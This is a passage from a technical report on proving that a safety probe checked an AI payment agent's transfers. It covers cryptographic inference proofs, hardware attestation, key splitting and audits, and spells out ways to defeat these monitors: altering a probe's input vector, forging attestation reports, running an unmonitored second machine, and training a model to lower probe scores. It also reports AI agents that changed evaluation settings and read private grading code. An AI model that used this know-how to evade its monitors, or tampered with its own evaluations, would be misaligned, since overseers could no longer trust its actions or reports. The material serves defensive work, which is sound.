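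Another difficulty, according to Song, is that most such systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the operator serves one that uses floating-point numbers. The two versions can produce different words when the top candidates score almost equally, and then an honest operator cannot prove its reply. In a zero-knowledge system, even this failure leaks information, because it depends on the hidden activations.

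FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, proves parts of the floating-point computation that actually ran. It works in five steps:

1. The operator publishes an identifier that commits it to the model's weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. A one-time proof shows that the identifier is well formed.

2. While the model runs, hooks record the inputs and outputs of each large operation.

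3. After the reply, the operator commits to this record, called the trace, with a Merkle tree.

4. A hash of the commitment determines which operations and which token choices to check, so the operator cannot pick them freely.

5. The operator proves in zero knowledge that each selected output follows from its recorded inputs, within the rounding error that the hardware is allowed to make.

The proof guarantees that the share of wrong computation, σ, and the share of tokens that break the selection rule, ρ, are each below a set threshold, which is 0.5 by default. An operator could get almost half of the computation wrong and still be within the limits. Song chose these values because the usual ways to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, make nearly all of the computation wrong.

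The number of checks follows from the same formula as before, with one complication. An operator that dislikes the selected checks can add a new salt, get a new hash and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰:

2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

With σ = 0.5, k must be at least 104, and Song uses 105 to leave room for other errors. The system makes 105 checks each on prompt processing, output processing and token choice, or 315 in all. If an outsider supplies the random seed after the operator has committed, 153 checks are enough for a weaker guarantee, with an error of at most one in a million. Thresholds of 0.1 would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work.

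In one series of tests, the checking program accepted the genuine proof and rejected all 13 false ones, which included cases with quantised weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. But proving is slow. The first version took over an hour to prove a 152-token exchange with Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, or about 1,000 times as long as the model took to produce the reply. A newer version with 153 checks took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as producing the reply. Recording the trace also reduced the engine's throughput by 1% to 13% in tests with a 4-billion-parameter model.

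Song therefore suggests proving only about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the operator has committed to all of them. At this sampling rate, a single fraudulent payment would have about a 99% chance of going unproved.

### Spot checks along a path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by giving up zero knowledge and accepting a weaker guarantee. The operator commits to all the activations from one run. The checker picks a number at random from the model's output and recomputes it from the committed numbers that feed into it. It then picks one of those numbers, recomputes it the same way, and continues back to the input, which the operator cannot change. Checking isolated numbers at random works less well, because two related models often differ noticeably only in their later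 layers.

The paper compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, on Llama-2-7B. The last two rows give results for Song's system on a much smaller model.

| Method | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paths | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms for the commitment | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve-Next, 315 checks | Qwen3-0.6B | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
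| FlashProve-Next, 153 checks | Qwen3-0.6B | 570 s | 8 MB | 11 s |

Anchuri and colleagues formally analyse only the case where an operator runs a substantially different model and submits that model's genuine activations. They also tried to forge activations that fit the approved model's weights, and none of about 3.5 million tested paths through the forgeries came close to passing. This is encouraging but does not rule out a cleverer forgery. The checker also sees some of the activations and weights, which an operator with a secret model may not accept.

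### What a proof would need to cover a probe

None of these systems proves a probe's verdict. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version and suggests giving each one its own identifier. Separate identifiers suit classifiers that take text as input, but a probe takes a vector from inside the main model, so its proof has to refer to the same trace as the main model's.

The operator would first have to add w, b, the threshold, the layer and the token position to the published identifier. The trace already stores a single copy of each vector that passes between layers, so every later operation reads the same copy. The probe would read the vector for layer 16 at the last token of the tool call.

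Every proof would also have to include the probe's arithmetic. Song selects operations at random in proportion to the computation they require, and the probe accounts for about 4,000 of the roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so random selection would almost never pick it. FlashProve-Next already has mandatory checks, such as checking at every step that a tool call follows the required format.

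The origin of h would remain a weak point. An insider could run the model correctly, replace h with a harmless vector at layer 16 and continue from that vector. A 60-token tool call on a 32-layer model has 3,840 blocks, counting two per layer, and only one of them would be wrong. Each of Song's checks also covers the three blocks beneath the selected one, so selecting any of four blocks would reveal the change. If all blocks take the same amount of compute, 105 checks would find it about 10% of the time, and the insider could try again with a new salt. The guarantee also does not apply, because the share of wrong computation is far below the threshold of one half.

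Requiring a proof of the block that produces h would not be enough, because the insider could alter that block's inputs instead. To prevent this, the operator would have to prove all 16 layers for every token that influences h, which is about half of the model's computation. This is closer to Gailly and colleagues' approach than to a spot check.

The path method has a similar weakness. A path could start from the probe's score instead of the model's output, but the insider might then alter a single component of h. If the component's weight is 0.05, lowering the component by 20 lowers the score by 1, enough to turn a score of 0.9 into a pass. Only one path in 4,096 would start at that component.

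Song's proof shows that the operator has a valid trace, but it doesn't show that the probe ran before the payment went out, because the operator can create the trace afterward. To ensure that the probe runs first, the gate would have to hold the payment until it has checked the proof, and proving took almost ten minutes even for the small model that Song tested.

For now, only hardware attestation covers the probe itself with overhead low enough for an operator to use it on every payment. Random reruns complement it well because they do not depend on the chip maker and can reveal a TEE failure.

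| Method | What it shows about the payment | Cost | What the relying party still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation with signed records | Approved code computed and signed this verdict | 1% to 8% of throughput on well-configured GPUs | Chip makers, and whoever reviewed the code |
| Rerunning a random sample | The score is right, if the payment is in the sample | One model run per check | The auditor, who sees the weights and messages |
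| Committed features (Liu) | The committed features resemble the approved model's | At most 2.1% more time at batch size 32 | The operator, for the link between features and input |
| Proof of the probe's arithmetic (*LatentAudit*) | Some set of activations gives this score | 11.2 ms reported, probably for a small circuit | The operator, for the activations |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | A substantially different model probably did not produce the output | 5.8 ms and 3.4 MB | The assumption that forging activations is hard |
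| Proof of sampled operations (Song) | More than half of the computation followed the approved model | About 100 times the model's running time | Cryptographic assumptions, and the source of the published identifier |
| Proof of the whole model (Gailly and colleagues) | The approved model produced the output; a probe could be added | About a minute per 86 to 174 tokens on small models | Cryptographic assumptions, and the source of the approved model's commitment |

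## Protecting the proof from insiders and the operator

Random reruns and hardware attestation both rely on some part of the system being out of a cheater's reach. The 4,800-euro payment depends on a manifest, a gate, several keys and a physical machine. Individual employees have legitimate access to some of these, and the operator may have access to all of them. The table orders the threats by who carries them out and refers to the seven claims behind "the probe ran" by number.

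| Who acts | Claims most at risk | What would reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless engineer | 2 (probe loaded unaltered), 7 (no other route) | A hash check that stops start-up; the bank's list of transfers |
| Single insider | 1 (right probe specified), 7 | Two signatures on every manifest; the bank's list |
| AI agent with internal access | 1, 2 and 7, perhaps on many machines at once | Approval keys that no agent can use; measured settings |
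| Operator as a whole | 1 and 7, and also 2 to 6 if it can forge hardware reports | An outside co-signer; machines in somebody else's custody |
| Hardware maker | 2 to 6 | Evidence from a second maker's hardware; random reruns |

### Mistakes and unapproved changes

A careless engineer is the easiest threat to handle, because they are not trying to hide anything. If they install last month's probe, its hash does not match the manifest and the agent does not start. A flag that sends payments around the gate is harder to notice, especially if it also stops the logs, as one did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But if only the gate has the bank key, those payments fail at the bank and the engineer finds out the same day.

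An insider who acts on purpose will look for a change that nobody has to approve. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, reported two such changes in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change violated its policies and circumvented its code review.

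xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review and, as Cheddar reported, to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Publication lets anyone read a prompt but does not prove that Grok is using it. Attestation could provide that link. If Grok had run on a measured machine, with the hash of its prompt in a signed manifest, an app that checked the hash would have rejected the first reply after the change.

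Attestation would not have shown who made the change or why. If the same employee could have signed a new manifest alone, the altered prompt would also have come with valid evidence. The payment probe has the same weakness if a single signature can approve a bias of −100.

### AI agents with internal access

An AI agent that writes and deploys code can have as much access as an engineer, and it may be able to weaken checks, including those on its own behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private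 grading code.

If those computers had measured the evaluation settings each time they loaded them, the next attestation report would have contained an unexpected value, and anyone who checked it would have known not to trust the results. The report would not have revealed that the agents had read the grading code, because reading a file does not change its hash. It also would not have stopped them from running commands. If the agents had also been able to use an engineer's signing key, the new settings would have looked approved.

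The approval key should be on a separate device with its own screen and a button that software on the engineer's laptop cannot press. The device should show which manifest fields have changed. Otherwise, an agent could describe a new threshold as a routine update, and the engineer might approve it without looking further.

### Dividing the keys

The gate can refuse any manifest without signatures from two different people. This rule belongs in the gate's measured code, because an employee may be able to skip a review that only office procedure requires. The approvers' public keys belong there too. If they were in an ordinary settings file, an insider could add a key and provide both signatures.

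Suppose three employees can approve manifests, and each has a 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of the key. If one signature is enough, the chance that somebody can approve a bad manifest is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the gate requires two, the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

which is a hundred times lower. The company can still approve changes when one of the three is ill. But the calculation assumes that the three fail independently. That would be wrong if one administrator managed all their devices, or if all three relied on the same AI agent to read the changes for them.

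A second signature adds little if the second signer just trusts the first. Nobody can tell whether a probe is weak by looking at its 4,097 numbers, but the second signer can retrain the probe from the saved activations, compare the hashes and run the test set.

The company should also divide the work so that no single person controls the whole path from probe to payment:

| Item | Who controls it | What that party could do alone |
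|---|---|---|
| Probe and threshold | Safety team | Propose a weaker probe, which the gate rejects without a second signature |
| Gate code | Payments team | Build an altered gate, which does not receive the bank key |
| Verdict-signing key | Nobody, because the measured software generates it | Nothing |
| Service that releases the bank key | The manufacturer's auditor | Release the key to the wrong machine, whose payments would appear on the bank statement without records |

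The operator employs both teams, so its management could order them to cooperate. But if the gate requires one signature from the operator and one from the manufacturer's auditor, the operator cannot put a weaker probe into use on its own. The auditor then has to be available whenever the probe needs replacing, and losing the auditor's key could block every update until the parties agree on a new one.

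### Monitoring that both sides have to sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a protocol that applies joint signing to the scope of monitoring. The protocol is motivated by the concern that AI companies monitor chats for safety but could use the same systems for surveillance. The companies they monitor cannot verify that the stated scope is accurate.

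In the protocol, the monitor and the monitored party sign a document called a Plan. An open-source language model inside an attested TEE then classifies queries according to the Plan, and it never evaluates queries outside the agreed scope. Both parties must sign again to change the scope. The protocol is mainly for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the AI company does not keep their messages. The customer can verify that monitoring stays within the Plan, and the AI company still receives the results it needs for safety.

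The probe manifest could serve as the Plan for the payment agent. The operator then could not weaken the probe secretly or replace it with one that searches the manufacturer's emails for trade secrets. The manufacturer also could not have the probe relaxed for its own convenience.

Requiring both signatures also lets either side veto an urgent repair. If the operator discovers on a Saturday that fraudsters can evade the probe, it may have to wait until Monday for the second signature. The parties could agree in advance that one signature is enough to lower the threshold, because this can block more payments but can never release one that the old threshold would have blocked. New probe weights could release such a payment, so they should always need both signatures. An insider could still misuse the exception to stop all payments, but the manufacturer would notice that at once.

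### A second machine without the probe

Even a jointly signed manifest applies only to machines that use it. Gloria Z points out that a host can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model or without monitoring. The two machines are isolated, so the first machine's report is the same whether or not the second exists. An auditor could verify the report from every declared machine and still miss an undeclared one.

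Gloria Z mainly addresses international agreements to limit AI, where the hidden work would be large. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, hiding 1% of the computation would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship programme supported Gloria Z's work.

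A fraudulent payment requires far less computation. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5.5 × 10¹³ operations to process 3,460 tokens. One of those GPUs could in principle perform them in about a twentieth of a second. Measuring a data centre's electricity use or total computation would never reveal such a small workload.

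Releasing the decryption key for the model's weights only to attested machines does not stop an operator that has its own copy of the weights. A thief could also use one of the many freely available models that can write a transfer to a chosen account.

For payments, keeping the bank key behind the gate is more effective. To protect against the operator as a whole, the manufacturer should register the gate's key with the bank and make sure the operator cannot add another. This works only for actions that require a credential. A second machine could still write phishing emails or give customers bad advice without going through the gate.

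Traffic reconciliation looks for undeclared work by comparing what enters and leaves the servers with the work the operator has declared. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a version for agreements between rival states. Network taps record the traffic, but the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. The verifier later picks random samples, and the operator must supply the original data to a sealed environment, which reruns the work and discloses only what both sides have agreed to share. Traffic that doesn't match any declared work could indicate an unmonitored model.

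Cankaya assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, so random checks can deter cheating without finding every case. The condition is

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

To deter a theft of 48,000 euros that has a 1% chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to exceed 4.8 million euros. A company with a reputation and long contracts may have that much to lose, but an employee who plans to leave the country the next day probably does not.

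The design is a working draft. Cankaya acknowledges that a flipped bit or a bug in the checking software could also cause a mismatch, so the two sides need a procedure for distinguishing faults from fraud. Somebody also has to guard the taps and their cables. Gloria Z discusses further checks, such as giving a GPU a computation it can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. She concludes, however, that nobody has a settled design for proving that declarations are complete.

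### Forged hardware reports

Unlike an insider at a keyboard, the operator can also open the machine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could observe the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory by placing a device between the two. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

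The underlying weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, and an observer can learn secrets from the repetitions. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design protects up to a terabyte.

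| Maker | What the researchers did | What it could mean for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Extracted the key behind a fully updated machine's attestation reports | The operator could forge a report for any software and any signing key |
| AMD | Extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine | The operator could copy the verdict-signing key |
| Nvidia | Presented another computer's GPU report as their own | The operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU |

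The operator could use a forged report to certify its own verdict-signing key. Claims 2 to 6 would then have no support, but every check at the gate would still pass. The bank's list would not reveal the fraud either, because every payment would have a record. An auditor who reran a random sample of payments could still find invented scores if the sample included any.

The makers do not plan to fix this. Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the weakness will remain as long as the machines are in use.

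A newer attack does not require physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation reports of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker needs full control of the host, including its firmware. An operator has that control, and an AI agent with enough privileges could gain it.

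The secret lets its holder forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring a recent version does not help. AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. A relying party can refuse reports from that generation of processors, and should do so for the payment agent.

These attacks weaken the case for attestation but do not remove it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but describes it as a significant additional layer of defence. Without confidential computing, an employee with administrator rights could change a probe score directly in memory.

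### Who has custody of the machine

TEEs for servers rely on whoever runs the data centre for physical security. This works reasonably well when the agent's operator rents a machine from a cloud provider. The operator has a motive to cheat but no physical access to the memory. The provider has that access, but it also has guards and cameras, and it has little to gain from getting one fraudulent payment approved. An attack would require the two companies to cooperate, or one to bribe the other's staff.

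An operator that owns the building has both a motive to tamper with the servers and physical access to them. The guards and technicians work for it, and no outsider would see them open a server. Hardware that protects a tenant against its host therefore offers much weaker protection against an operator that is its own host.

An attestation report does not normally reveal which of these situations applies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google's cloud firmware. Google publishes the program files, and anyone who runs them on an Intel machine in a basement gets a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

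Some providers add their own signature. At the time of the Ritual employee's post, Amazon's Nitro and Microsoft's Azure did so, but Google's reports for Intel TDX had no provider signature. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's owner signs its processor's identifier, but the tools were not yet available. Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular provider has possession of particular machines. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users accept only listed processors that they know are in secure places.

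An endorsement exposes someone who falsely claims that a machine in a basement belongs to Google, but it does not protect against the machine's rightful owner. If the operator signs a statement that the machine is in its own building, the manufacturer learns only that the operator can open the machine.

The manufacturer should therefore ask the operator to rent its machines from an unrelated company and to list the machines' processors in advance. If the operator insists on using its own building, outsiders have to watch the hardware. Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they handle, along with random inspections. A small manufacturer could not pay for this, but a group of large customers or a regulator might.

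### The makers' own keys

Intel, AMD and Nvidia could forge a machine's reports without opening it. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. A thief who stole a maker's keys, or a government that forced the maker to cooperate, could do the same. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect more of the hardware, but they would still find it difficult to check what a factory had produced.

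For now, a relying party can spread its trust over several chip makers. The gate could require two passes for a large payment, one from an Intel machine and one from an AMD machine at a different provider, so that a forger would have to defeat both. The Ritual employee points out in the post that each independent machine improves integrity but weakens confidentiality, because secrets can leak from one more place. The manufacturer's emails and the model's weights would be at two sites instead of one, and the computation would double.

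Both machines would probably use Nvidia GPUs, so they would still share a manufacturer. An 8-billion-parameter model can also run on a CPU, though more slowly, so one machine could do without a GPU. The two machines would then round slightly differently and might disagree about a payment. The gate should block any payment that only one of them passes.

### Signatures that have to last

Every attestation report and verdict record also depends on the mathematics of digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both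 companies now plan to switch their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Because the algorithms are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings concern attestation. Shen and Qin describe how AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. Regardless of the findings, a large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, so it will eventually be replaced.

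Old records are the main reason to start early. Suppose somebody learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2032. The payment from 2026 is already complete, and the gate checked its record while the signature was still secure. But an auditor who reopens the case in 2033 could no longer tell the genuine record from a new forgery dated 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns of "trust now, exploit later" threats as well as the theft of encrypted data for later decryption.

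The operator can change the algorithm of the verdict-signing key with a software update, but the chip's own key may be fixed. The NSA warned on 2 December that hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). If the verdict key is post-quantum but the report that certifies it is not, a forger can attack the report. The agency tells buyers to require post-quantum cryptography in their purchases and to plan for replacing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Its instructions are for US national security systems, but the same reasoning applies to a server that will sign payment verdicts for years.

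Stern (2026) lists the signature schemes in the NSA's current suite, which are ML-DSA-87 for general use and LMS or XMSS for firmware. LMS and XMSS would be risky for signing verdicts because their keys contain parts that must never sign twice, and a host could make them do so by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine. ML-DSA-87 has no such restriction, but each signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. A million verdicts a day would need about 4.6 gigabytes of storage daily for signatures alone.

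Until chips with post-quantum keys are available, the auditor can protect the existing evidence by signing the day's hardware reports and the latest hash chain value with ML-DSA-87 every day, then entering the result in a transparency log. Someone who could forge ECDSA signatures in 2032 still could not add a record to a day in 2026.

The new schemes may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, although experts told MeriTalk that it falls far short of breaking either in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced on 5 December. To let the operator replace a scheme without redesigning the system, each record should name its signature algorithm inside the signed data, and the gate should accept only algorithms listed in its measured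 code.

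## Testing the gate and reading its records

The checks on keys, hashes and nonces are software, so any of them may contain a bug or fail to run. The manufacturer's auditor can test for this by causing each failure on purpose and looking at what the bank received. Once the gate is in service, the auditor also needs checks that do not interrupt payments and a measurement of how much fraud the probe catches.

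### An acceptance test

The auditor connects the gate to a test account and first tests it without introducing any faults. The gate has to pay a genuine 4,800-euro invoice and block a known fraudulent one that scores 0.9. If the auditor skipped the genuine invoice, a gate that blocked everything would pass every later fault test. The auditor then introduces one fault at a time, checks the test account, undoes the fault and confirms that genuine payments work again.

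| Step | What the auditor does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the probe | Deletes the probe file and restarts the machine | The loader stops and the agent accepts no requests |
| 2. Change one byte | Flips the lowest bit of one weight and restarts | The hash differs from the manifest and the loader stops |
| 3. Use the wrong layer | Starts a build in which the probe reads layer 15 | The measurement differs and the key service withholds the key |
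| 4. Move the threshold | Enters 1000 in the manifest, then in an environment variable, then in a request | The manifest's signature fails, and the other two entries never let the 0.9 payment through |
| 5. Stop the process | Kills the probe after the agent has written the call | The gate blocks after two seconds and ignores a late verdict |
| 6. Replay a record | Resubmits a used record with the same transfer | The gate finds the nonce already used and pays nothing |
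| 7. Alter the action | Changes 4,800 to 48,000 after the TEE has signed | The action hashes differ and the gate blocks |
| 8. Let the attestation expire | Cuts off new attestation reports for more than two minutes | The gate rejects verdicts signed with that machine's key |

The gate also has to log the right reason for each refusal. Verdict records expire after 30 seconds, so the replay has to happen within that time to test the nonce check. After that, the gate would refuse the record because of its age. In step 2, the flipped bit barely changes the score, so only the hash comparison can detect it.

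Step 3 covers only unapproved builds. If a programmer counted the layers from 0 and the auditor approved the mistake, every hash would match even though the probe read the wrong layer. To find such an error, the auditor can run a few reference invoices through a separate copy of the model, compute the scores directly from layer 16 and compare them with the verdict records, allowing for rounding.

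### How much 3,000 clean trials show

The arithmetic is the same as for rerunning a random sample of payments. If the gate failed to stop a certain fault 0.1% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of stopping it in every one of 3,000 independent trials. A run with no failures therefore supports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same relation to calculate that a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the gate failed once in 3,000 trials, the upper limit would rise to about 0.16%, although the auditor would normally fix the bug and start counting again. The 100 trials with altered reports in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment support a limit of only about 3%.

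The limit applies to each fault separately. If the auditor divides 3,000 trials equally among the eight steps, each step gets 375 trials and its limit is 0.8%. Repetition is more useful for some steps than for others. A hash comparison gives the same answer every time, so running it 3,000 times on one file adds almost no evidence. The result of killing the probe depends on timing, so the auditor should kill it at many different moments, with full and empty batches, and with and without cached prompts.

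The 0.1% is a share of the times the fault occurs. If the probe is down for 1,000 of a million actions a day, the gate would release at most about one of those 1,000. The figure covers only the eight faults tested, which do not include an insider registering a second bank key.

### Test inputs and score distributions

While the gate is in service, the auditor can test it with fraudulent invoices, all of which it must block. The invoices are payable to an account that the manufacturer controls, so no money is lost if the gate fails. The auditor also compares the scores with earlier ones, because a drop from 2.4 to 0.3 on the same invoice means that something has changed, even though the gate still blocks it.

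These invoices have to reach every machine. If one machine in 100 has a broken probe and the load balancer distributes 100 test invoices at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them reaches the broken machine.

Scores from normal operation can also reveal faults. If the probe normally blocks 1% of payments, the chance of 1,000 payments in a row without a block is about 1 in 23,000. At a million payments a day, 1,000 payments take 86 seconds, so the lack of blocks would reveal a bias of −100 within minutes. If a fault fed the probe only zeros, every score would equal the bias, −3.1. Neither sign would appear if an insider disabled the probe for a single payment.

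Smaller shifts are harder to find. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured probes before and after public updates to open models, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. After another update, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. The paper compares five checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, and counts a probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate changed by a factor of two or more. The table leaves out the fifth check, which flagged only 47.9% of the damaged probes.

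| Check after the update | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUC, or a low AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False-alarm rate estimated from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts' scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false alarms on the same stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

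The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises too many alarms because it also reacts to changes far from the threshold. For the payment probe, the direct count is the easiest to explain and nearly the best in both columns. The stored prompts need protection from tampering because operators may use them to choose a new threshold. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The manifest should therefore include a hash of the stored prompts.

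Harmless prompts cannot reveal every attack. The researchers also simulated an attacker who controls a model update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. In three of five attempts on one of the three categories, the share of cases the probe caught fell by at least ten percentage points, but neither the AUC nor the estimated false-alarm rate revealed the drop. Between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts per category were enough to expose all three attempts. However, the researchers designed this check after seeing the attacks, and nobody tried to evade it. The auditor should keep the fraudulent test invoices secret, replace them regularly and cover each known type of fraud.

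### A million actions and 999,200 records

Suppose the operator runs the payment agent for many customers. One day the bank's log lists 1,000,000 transfers, and the verdict chain contains 999,200 pass records and no overrides. The gap of 800 is only a net figure, because transfers without records and records without transfers partly cancel. The auditor has to match the entries one by one, using the action hash and the idempotency key. The result might look like this:

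| Result of matching | Entries |
|---|---|
| Transfer with its own pass record | 999,050 |
| Second log entry for a transfer that the gate resent and the bank paid once | 600 |
| Transfer just after midnight, with a record in the previous day's chain | 140 |
| Transfer by a maintenance script that still had an old bank key | 180 |
| Transfer that nobody can explain | 30 |
| Pass record with no transfer that day, because the bank rejected it or paid after midnight | 150 |

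The first five rows add up to 1,000,000, and the first and last add up to 999,200. Of the 950 log entries without a record that day, 740 have a harmless explanation, and the other 210 are payments that bypassed the gate. These are only 0.02% of the total, but the auditor cannot treat them as a random sample, because a fraudster who found the old bank key would send every fraudulent payment that way. The operator should cancel the key at once and trace all 210 payments.

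The auditor should also search the bank's log for transfers that match a block record, since a match means somebody sent a payment the probe had rejected. Running this check hourly instead of nightly would leave less time for the money to become unrecoverable.

With a fail-open gate, a 69-second outage would leave 800 transfers without a record. The auditor cannot distinguish those transfers from deliberate bypasses unless the gate signs a separate record of each release during an outage.

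### What a valid pass is worth

Now suppose that every transfer has a valid record, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the probe catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented. A million actions then give the following results:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
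| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Ten harmful payments go out with valid records. A pass lowers the probability that a payment is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. If the probe caught only 43% of harmful payments, the rate McKenzie and colleagues measured for high-stakes conversations, the probability after a pass would be about 1 in 17,000.

A block is weak evidence of fraud, because there are 111 false alarms for every harmful payment caught. Reviewing all the blocked payments at two minutes each would take 42 people a full working day.

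The table also helps the operator decide what to improve. If the gate failed to enforce 0.1% of its blocks, about one more harmful payment would get through every 11 days, whereas the probe misses ten a day. Raising the probe's catch rate from 90% to 91% would prevent more harm than perfecting the gate, as long as nobody deliberately exploits the gate's failures.

False alarms accumulate when a task involves several tool calls. With a 1% rate per call and independent errors, the probe would interrupt 9.6% of harmless ten-call tasks. Gao therefore recommends measuring false alarms per task. One of Gao's tests also shows that a high AUC can be misleading. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool's result contains hidden instructions, much like the fraudster's email. A probe on averaged activations had an AUC of 0.92 for individual runs, but at a threshold meant to keep false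 alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 successful attacks.

The study's main probe, which read the last token, caught two of the 38. At a threshold meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, it caught about half, but the actual false alarm rate was 18.7%. The sample was small, and each case combined ten attempts at one task, so these rates do not apply directly to single payments.

### Error rates in the Gemini study

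Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, on a much larger scale. They trained the probes on 3,175 prompts and conversations, nearly all short, and tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to a million tokens. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The probe they selected scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same inputs.

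| | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed, short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
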